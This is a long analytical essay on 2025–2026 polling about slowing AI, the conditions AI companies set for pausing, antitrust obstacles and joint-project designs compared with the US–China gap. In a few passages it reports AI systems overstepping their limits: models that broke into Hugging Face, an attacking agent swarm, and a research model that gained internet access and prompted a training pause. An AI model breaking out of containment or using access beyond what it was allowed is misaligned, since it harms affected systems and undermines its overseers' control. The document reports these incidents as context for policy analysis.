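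Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of AI, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI, not stop it. The recent news probably didn't create these attitudes, since the share of adults in Quinnipiac's poll who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had changed little since March.

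### How the wording changes the answer

In two 2025 polls, most respondents preferred careful AI development to rapid development, though only one poll mentioned China. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast) reports that 77% of respondents to the Axios Harris 100 Poll said businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% favoured rapid advances. In December, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach, to manage potential risks to the United States, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

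So mentioning China seems to have made almost no difference. But Fox News added a national interest to both sides of the question, and their effects may have cancelled out.

Asking the same people twice is more informative. In an older poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limited it. It then asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and repeated the question. Support for the fastest development rose 14 points, from about 19% to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. This is a large effect for a single argument, but people had just heard the case for speed and may have guessed which answer the pollster expected. A political campaign would repeat the argument for months, but its opponents would also respond.

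Advocates of caution can also choose favourable wording. TIME reports that the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower development, polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone worried about China could easily choose it.

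The table compares the main trade-off questions, including one from Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*.

| Pollster | Date and sample | Cautious option | Faster option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 2024, 1,040 Americans | Controlled approach that keeps dangerous tools from adversaries | Be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% cautious in each party |
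| Change Research | March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | Strict rules, even if they slow innovation | Fewer rules, even if risk increases | 62% to 20% |
| Gallup | 2025, adults | Maintain safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Fastest development, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Axios Harris | 2025, general public | Get AI right, even if slower | Advance rapidly, even with mistakes | 77% to 23% |
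| Fox News | December 2025, registered voters | Careful approach to manage risks to the US | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Lighter rules | Majority cautious |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026, adults | Require independent safety standards, even if slower | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% |

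The gap between the 2025 Gallup and Change Research results probably has little to do with China. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which sounds like leaving things as they are, while Change Research asked about strict ones and described the alternative as promoting innovation and competitiveness.

Answers also depend on how many options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. About half that share chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll a year later, which also offered the option of slowing down.

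Some of these polls have weaker samples than others. AP-NORC and the Pew Research Center use randomly recruited panels. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports that the institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters used commercial web panels. Weighting can correct such a panel for age or education, but not for every difference between people who sign up for online surveys and everyone else. Polls with both kinds of sample favour caution by wide margins, so weak sampling is unlikely to explain the result. A bigger problem is that people can favour safety in a poll without giving anything up.

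### Wanting to lead without wanting to hurry

The public looks keener on a race in polls that don't ask people to trade anything away. In Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race*, six in ten of 1,509 adults said in summer 2025 that they were at least somewhat concerned about foreign nations winning, though only a third were very or extremely concerned. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public's view broadly matches the White House's picture of a race for dominance. That fairly describes what people hope will happen, but these questions don't show what they would give up for it.

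Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm among 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026. In that survey, 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, which brings the total to 77%, close to Gallup's 79%. The share who chose "extremely" or "very" was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%), and higher among people aged 65 and over (56%) than those under 30 (26%).

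Most Americans do not think their country is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced, 12% said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15% were confident the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Support for faster development is much lower than we would expect if fear of falling behind automatically made people want speed.

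Americans also seem open to developing AI with friendly countries. In the Gallup survey, 42% wanted the United States to work with a broad coalition of allies, 19% with a few of its closest allies, and 14% alone. Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to prefer the broad coalition (58% to 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone. When Fox News asked voters in May 2026 whether the country should coordinate with others on regulating AI, they split 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. Allies are easier to accept than unnamed "other countries", which might include China, and people may be more willing to share research than authority over the rules.

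### What surveys in China can show

International surveys in China have mostly asked whether people trust AI and expect to benefit from it. The answers are much more positive than in the United States. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

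Each company asked the same question in both countries, but the samples differ. Ipsos surveys people online and cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. They have probably had more contact with AI than people in poorer, rural areas, and more reason to like it.

Political caution may also affect the answers. To measure it, researchers can use a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Some of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference in the average count gives an estimate of the share who agree with it. Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in a 2024 study of support for the Chinese Communist Party. More than 90% of people expressed support when asked directly, but the estimate from the list experiments was between 50% and 70%.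 Criticising a chatbot is much safer than criticising the party, so surveys about AI are probably less distorted. A question about whether China should slow down and risk letting the United States lead would be more sensitive, because the government has made AI a national priority.

People who trust AI may still want rules for it. In April 2023 the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing surveyed several hundred people in China about the open letter that had just called for a pause. More than 90% supported a framework of ethics, safety and governance for large models, but only about a quarter supported a pause of at least six months. That figure isn't comparable to the 30% of Americans who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, because the questions were different and AI had advanced for more than three years between the two polls.

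None of these surveys measured whether people in China wanted to beat the United States or work with it. The Chinese government's support for international cooperation on AI does not show that the public shares it. Only 5% of Americans expect AI to improve relations between the two countries, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

### Do voters drive the policy?

Weakly held opinions put little pressure on a government. In a July 2026 poll of American voters by Puck (2026), 2% named AI as the most important issue facing the country and another 2% ranked it second. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*, also from July, 84% of likely voters chose threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or healthcare as their top issue. AI may have risen on such lists since September, but competition with China is only part of what people mean by AI. Fortune's *64%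 of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China a very important aim for AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of human control.

These views do not easily explain the Trump administration's policy. Most Republicans think AI is moving too fast, but Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. He has also ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws, although overriding such laws was the least popular proposal in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Officials who warn that regulation could end America's lead base their argument on what China will do rather than on what voters have asked for. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well.

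Public opinion may partly follow policy rather than drive it. Republicans might value American leadership in AI more because Trump keeps talking about it, though they might also have been more worried about China to begin with. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but they care about jobs and social stability. Public optimism about AI makes it easier for them to promote the technology, but it does not oblige them to race.

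Politicians could still fear blame for losing a race that voters never asked for. A Chinese breakthrough or an AI-assisted attack might change public opinion quickly. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% of Americans think AI attacks by foreign governments are at least somewhat likely. An official who expects to be blamed has a reason to race now, whatever current polls show.

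Little evidence supports the claim that the US government races because the public insists on it. Most Americans would like their country to lead, and most would accept slower development for safety, so a president has considerable freedom to choose either. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was a modest test of how Americans react to a Chinese success, and two months later, American voters preferred strict AI rules to fewer rules by three to one.

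## What did companies demand before they would slow down in 2026?

Most Americans said in polls that they would accept slower AI development, and during 2026 several AI companies said they wanted it too. Two of them slowed down briefly. The conditions a company sets for slowing further suggest which rival worries it most, but what each company did before anyone met those conditions also matters.

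### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a rule for stopping that didn't depend on what anyone else did. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February it switched to a new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which relies on a published safety plan, risk reports and outside reviews. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

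Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, the company now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development only if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

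Kaplan's explanation is probably sincere, since it is embarrassing for a company known for safety, but it may be incomplete. The old policy required a yes-or-no answer about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Kaplan did not say which competitors he meant, but they were probably American, since Anthropic estimates that Chinese developers are several months behind.

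In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development down or halt it for a while. A day earlier, OpenAI had said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Neither company promised to slow down.

### The calls of September

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August after its models broke into Hugging Face, Axios reports. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026). He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

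Pachocki said that OpenAI would withhold further scaling unilaterally as needed, so he did not make every slowdown depend on rivals. He also said that OpenAI was concentrating its research on recursive self-improvement because he believed this was the only way to remain at the frontier. He added that he did not mean that greatly accelerating such research was the right collective choice. This is very close to admitting that OpenAI was racing. But he named neither China nor any rival company, so we can't tell from the essay whom OpenAI was trying to keep up with.

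Anthropic's chief executive followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its title adapted from the employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

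Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hindered agreement. In the third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

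Sam Altman replied that day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but promised nothing, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had disagreed two days before the essay. Nvidia sells to all the racing companies, so it had the most obvious reason to dislike a slowdown.

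Altman went further on 14 September, saying that OpenAI would not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's existing safety rules had mainly covered the release of finished models. It was now writing a safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI*).

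### Conditions by speaker

The table lists what each speaker offered to do without waiting for others and what they wanted before doing more. It includes Anthropic's October prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it. The last entry for Amodei comes from his follow-up essay of 30 November.

| Speaker | Date | Offered at once | Wanted before doing more | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy | February | Match rivals' safety efforts | A lead over competitors and a significant risk of catastrophe | Position relative to rivals |
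| OpenAI | June | – | Rules set by democratic governments | Law |
| Scott Bessent, US Treasury | September | – | A Chinese pause | Chinese participation |
| Pachocki | September | Withhold scaling as needed | Shared safety standards and international coordination | Rivals, law and other states |
| Amodei | September | Outside evaluators | Common limits among democracies' companies, then talks with authoritarian states | US rivals and an antitrust waiver, then verified Chinese participation |
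| Altman | September | Outside evaluators and safety cases | – | None for first steps |
| Musk | September | – | – | None stated |
| Anthropic's prospectus | October | – | Limits on the whole industry | Action by rivals |
| Amodei | November | A delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day waiting period | Longer waiting periods for every frontier developer | Law; rejects a full pause because of authoritarian states |

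The company leaders mention China only as an obstacle to a complete pause or as the final stage of coordination. The earlier steps either need no one's permission or depend mainly on other American companies and the US government. Bessent, the only government official in the table, is also the only speaker who put China first.

The antitrust waiver is the most informative condition. It would let American competitors discuss slowing down together but would not affect DeepSeek, so a company that asks for one must think its American competitors are part of the problem.

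### Why an agreement might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds of agreement whatever the justification, and deals between competitors to limit output can be among them. Lawfare points out that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but that these details also make it look like an agreement among competitors about when to bring products to market.

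*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found real concern inside the labs that working together on safety would draw antitrust scrutiny. According to Constantin, Amodei asked Washington only to permit safety talks between the labs, not to join them. An American waiver would not cover Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. The only comparable protection the Commission has since written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

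A company can still slow down alone, or copy a rival's public promise without negotiating, as Altman did when he matched Amodei's commitment on evaluators. He was therefore right that the first steps needed no waiver. A limit on speed is different because each company would want to know that the others were keeping to it. Permission to talk could also be profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that September, and rivals allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products might find it easier to stop undercutting each other.

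### What the companies gave up

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was its longest known halt of its most advanced work that autumn, and it had little to do with Amodei's proposal. OpenAI did not wait for Anthropic or China to stop as well. But it kept selling and launching products. GPT-6 Sol came out on the third day of the pause and its replacement a week later, so the pause doesn't show that OpenAI would let a rival get ahead with customers.

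Anthropic's delay is better evidence because, by the company's own account, no incident forced it. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). If 533 signatories of the July statement were 9.8% of the company, as estimated, the employees who moved would be about 2% of its staff, but a larger share of its researchers.

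Releasing its next model six weeks late could cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion. That assumes the model would have raised revenue by a fifth from the third-quarter level of about $1.3 billion a week (1.3 × 0.2 × 6). Anthropic can easily afford that, and it may lose less. It was short of computing capacity in the summer, so it can use chips freed from pretraining to serve customers. It may also make up some of the time later.

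*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, which models how AI research might speed up as machines take it over. The group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although it thought this slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, and the training run can benefit from whatever Anthropic learns before January. The two assessments are compatible because Amodei was comparing the delay with the gap between companies, not estimating when dangerous AI would arrive.

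Anthropic also promised, perhaps more importantly, that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's model with superintelligence (ASI) as the milestone, and reported the result in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

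| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

Both teams used the same model, so the first and third columns of estimates are not independent checks on each other. The projections assume that developers apply the wait repeatedly throughout the acceleration. These waits add up over successive generations of AI, but each slows research less than one might expect because researchers can keep using the previous generation, which is only slightly worse.

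In September, Amodei said that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock estimate that the wait Anthropic has adopted would provide about a tenth of a year, and that a legally required 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

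### Washington, Beijing and investors

The Trump administration had rejected a pause before Amodei asked for slower progress. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. His argument assumes that China would keep going whatever Americans did. That is plausible, but the administration had not tested it by offering China a joint pause.

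On 29 September, while OpenAI's training pause was still in force, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On that occasion, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei later pointed out that the accord also encouraged something like his embedded evaluators. The companies therefore got support for his first step, but without the binding limits he wanted for the second.

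The administration was less consistent about holding American AI back than Bessent's remark suggests. Parekh recalls that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. China had not agreed to do the same. But officials may have seen a ban on sales as less risky than a halt to training, since a company can keep training models it can't sell.

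Alongside a state visit in September, the White House also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could help each side tell an accident from an attack, but it commits neither to slow down. Beijing did not endorse Amodei's call when American executives did, and the *Qiushi* essay two months later contained no request for Chinese developers to build more slowly. Washington had ruled out a pause, so China's leaders had no American offer to respond to.

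AI shares fell in September in the days after Amodei's first essay, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI assets could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown might hurt the whole economy. That gives the White House a domestic reason to dislike a slowdown, though it usually cites China.

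Investors seemed much calmer about the actual delay. On 30 November, when Amodei announced it, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery already under way. Investors may also have thought the delay too short to matter, or welcomed a company that looked careful. Still, the rise suggests that a leading company can postpone a training run by six weeks without frightening its shareholders. If Anthropic didn't delay a run earlier because it feared how investors would react, that fear was probably exaggerated.

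### Were the leaders protecting their lead?

Some critics say the companies used talk of safety to keep competitors out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing approval rules so costly that cheap generic drugs never reach the market, and singles out restrictions on open-weight models as especially suspect. If the critics are right, we would expect the proposals to burden followers more than leaders, and the leaders to avoid any restraint that costs them money.

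There is some evidence that companies' actions did not match their leaders' public statements. Karpf (2026) observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was worried enough to ask everyone to slow down but not enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale. OpenAI's lobbying did not match its chief executive's promises either. Alex Bores, a New York legislator cited by Axios, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Karpf also doubts the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because governments can punish a bank that ignores its supervisor.

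Amodei's plan does not fit the theory well. The waiting period applies to a model that advances the frontier, so it delays whoever is ahead, while a follower could use its own weaker model at once. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be a minimum which states are free to exceed, and that compliance should not protect companies from being sued. A company mainly seeking legal protection would have asked for the opposite on both points. Amodei told critics in August that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026), and the waiting period, at least, supports that claim.

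The timing is also hard to explain by self-interest. Amodei called for a slowdown nine days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and four days after it announced the Navier–Stokes proof, which was an odd time for Anthropic to want to freeze the companies' ranking. Musk supported him although xAI was behind both OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share sale, which is costly if true, though OpenAI had missed internal revenue targets and may have had other reasons to wait. Self-interest probably shaped which measures the companies supported, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's six-week delay.

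### American rivals first, China later

A simpler explanation is that each American company was unwilling to slow down mainly because of the others. Martin describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. If so, we would expect them to ask for permission to coordinate, match each other's promises quickly and keep any delay of their own short, and they did all three. Kaplan's reason for dropping the pledge also fits, if he meant American competitors.

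Two companies acted before their rivals did, which contradicts the strict claim that nobody moves first. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators before OpenAI did, and it did not make the delay to its training run conditional on other companies delaying theirs. OpenAI stopped training after its own accident without waiting for other companies to act. Rivalry seems to limit how long a company will slow down alone more than whether it will.

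Amodei's estimates of the gaps between developers show why. He puts American frontier companies a few months apart at most and Chinese models rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If "a few months" means three, a leader that delayed six weeks would lose nearly half its lead over its closest American rival, but only 12% to 23% of its lead over Chinese developers. It could delay that long about twice before losing its lead over the American rival, and between four and nine times before losing its lead over the Chinese. These figures assume that each week of delay shortens the lead by a week, so a leader would have considerably more room under Lifland's model.

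Competition from China becomes a concern sooner for people who think a long slowdown is necessary. The slowdown of a year or two that Amodei discusses is already longer than the lead he describes, unless that lead grows. He hopes export controls will protect the lead, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and can take reasonable precautions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they draw on would be less capable. This argument applies better to a developer that keeps up by distilling American models than to a Chinese laboratory that has begun to lead.

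Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. They therefore disagree about China largely because they disagree about how long it takes to make AI safe.

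If companies were worried about China, we would expect them to accept delays of weeks and refuse delays of years, which is what they did. But a company worried only about its American rivals would also refuse to stop alone for years. To tell the two motives apart, Washington would first have to bind all the American developers to a pause. Outsiders could then see whether the developers still wanted to resume after six months because of China.

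## How much of the racing would a joint project remove?

A merger would bind American developers more firmly than the promises they made in 2026, because companies inside one organisation would have no separate models to rush out. How much they could then slow down would depend on who stayed outside and how close behind those outsiders were.

### Three designs

The simplest design is a merger of one country's developers. OpenAI nearly proposed one in its 2018 charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first. The charter left the details to be agreed case by case, and no merger has followed. A government could also create a national project by taking over the companies or hiring them.

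Under other proposals, allied democracies would share the work. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to jointly fund a laboratory that few could afford alone, as they do for CERN. But CERN's members had no competing businesses to close. A CERN for AI that operated alongside OpenAI and Google would be just another developer unless its members gave up their own frontier work.

The research group Forethought prefers Intelsat, an international organisation that built and owned a global satellite network, as a precedent. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN and the Manhattan Project are poor guides because people will use AGI mainly for commerce, not for science or war. The philosopher William MacAskill turned the idea into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

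Under MacAskill's plan, nine founding countries would ban frontier training outside the project. They are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build its models. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

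The third design includes both the United States and China. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They did not address whether states would agree to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares such monopolies to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. MacAskill's project could also become a project of this kind, since he would invite China to join as an ordinary member. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make China more likely to join.

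### How far behind are the rivals?

Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models in months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score on its index and counts back to the last time the best American model scored no higher, treating differences of up to one point as ties. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

The same method gives a much smaller gap between American companies. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, it scored 152.0. Google had passed that level with Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) on 18 November, so OpenAI was about three weeks behind. That gap is doubtful, because the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap. The best Chinese models scored about 145.3, still below OpenAI's o3 from April, so they were about eight months behind.

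The gap between Chinese and American models seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, the think tank that sponsored Gallup's survey, scores Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. The American frontier took about seven months to rise nine points from Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5, so a five-point gap equals a lag of roughly four months. Epoch AI separately found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

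The gap may have widened again since then. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months, citing export controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

Other estimates measure the gap in scores instead of time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. A small percentage gap can correspond to a long delay if all the leading models are close to full marks.

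The choice of tests matters even more. Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index at the end of October, adding real software engineering, scientific work and more private questions. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 65, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon both score 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. That is 28% below the leader, two months after China Daily reported a gap of 3%. Qi says the same model ranked fourth in the world on the old tests and now ranks twelfth. Developers can prepare for public questions, so the new index may measure ability more accurately, though it may also favour the kinds of work that American companies concentrate on.

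Release dates also add noise. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models arrive in jumps and seldom have identical scores. An analyst has to compare the follower with the nearest model above it, the nearest one below it or a smooth trend, and each choice gives a different gap. All these estimates also leave out unreleased models.

The largest estimates of the American lead are based on computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage in computing power at tenfold in late 2025 and equated this with a lead of one to two years. Chinese models have usually trailed by less, partly because their developers use chips efficiently and partly because ideas and model outputs cross borders more easily than chips.

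### How much slack would a merger add?

Slack is the time a leading developer could lose before its closest outside rival caught up. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's closest American rival is one month behind and the closest Chinese developer is seven months behind. The leader then has one month of slack. If all the American developers merge, their closest outside rival is Chinese, and slack rises by up to six months, to at most seven.

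The table repeats the sum with the estimates above and with Dario Amodei's.

| Estimates used | Closest US rival | Closest Chinese developer | Most slack a US merger adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1 month | 7 months | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's scores, December 2025 | 3 weeks | 8 months | About 7 months |
| SCSP's scores, 2026, assuming a US gap of one month | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months |
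| Amodei, reading "a few months" as three | 3 months | 6–12 months | 3–9 months |
| Ahmed's upper figure, with the ratio from Artificial Analysis | 1.5 months | 9 months | 7.5 months |

The last row uses the December index, where the gap between American companies is three points and the gap to China is 18. If every point takes the same time to gain, the gap between American companies is a sixth as long as the gap to China.

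A merger might therefore add three to nine months. That is a lot for a company that now worries about losing three weeks, but it is less than the extra year or two that Amodei discussed.

Adding allies would barely change the result at first, because their developers are behind the Chinese ones. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 12 points below o3, which puts it about nine months behind at the rate used above. Allies could help more if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany tightened limits on the supply of chip-making equipment to China, which would slow China down and lengthen the lead.

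If China joined too, the project would have no close rival except a member that cheated or a developer that had stayed out. A single holdout can undo much of the gain. By Epoch AI's method, xAI's Grok 4 was about four months behind the frontier in December 2025. If a merger had left xAI out then, the merged project's lead would have been about four months instead of eight.

A law could give American developers as much room to slow down as a merger would, if it limited them all to the same pace. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, favour pacing among American companies if no deal with China is possible. A merger would be easier to police, because inspectors would have only one organisation to watch, and the companies wouldn't need to check on one another. But Forethought lists abuse of power and reduced innovation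 among the downsides of centralising the work, and describes concentrated power as one of MacAskill's main hesitations about his own plan.

### Copying, theft and chip sales

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that Chinese developers would keep to their usual pace if the Americans slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer question that assumption. They distinguish what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels.

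Copying American models can lengthen or shorten the time a Chinese developer needs to catch up. If the project has a seven-month lead and stops completely, a developer that continues at its usual speed catches up in seven months. If half its progress depends on a supply of new American models, it slows to half speed and needs 14 months. But it can go on copying the models the project has already released, and if that doubles its usual speed, it catches up in three and a half months.

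*America First* makes the hopeful case that slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere. SCSP notes that test scores can't show how much of China's progress comes from distillation, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Copying can start quickly. SCSP repeats a claim that the Chinese company MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

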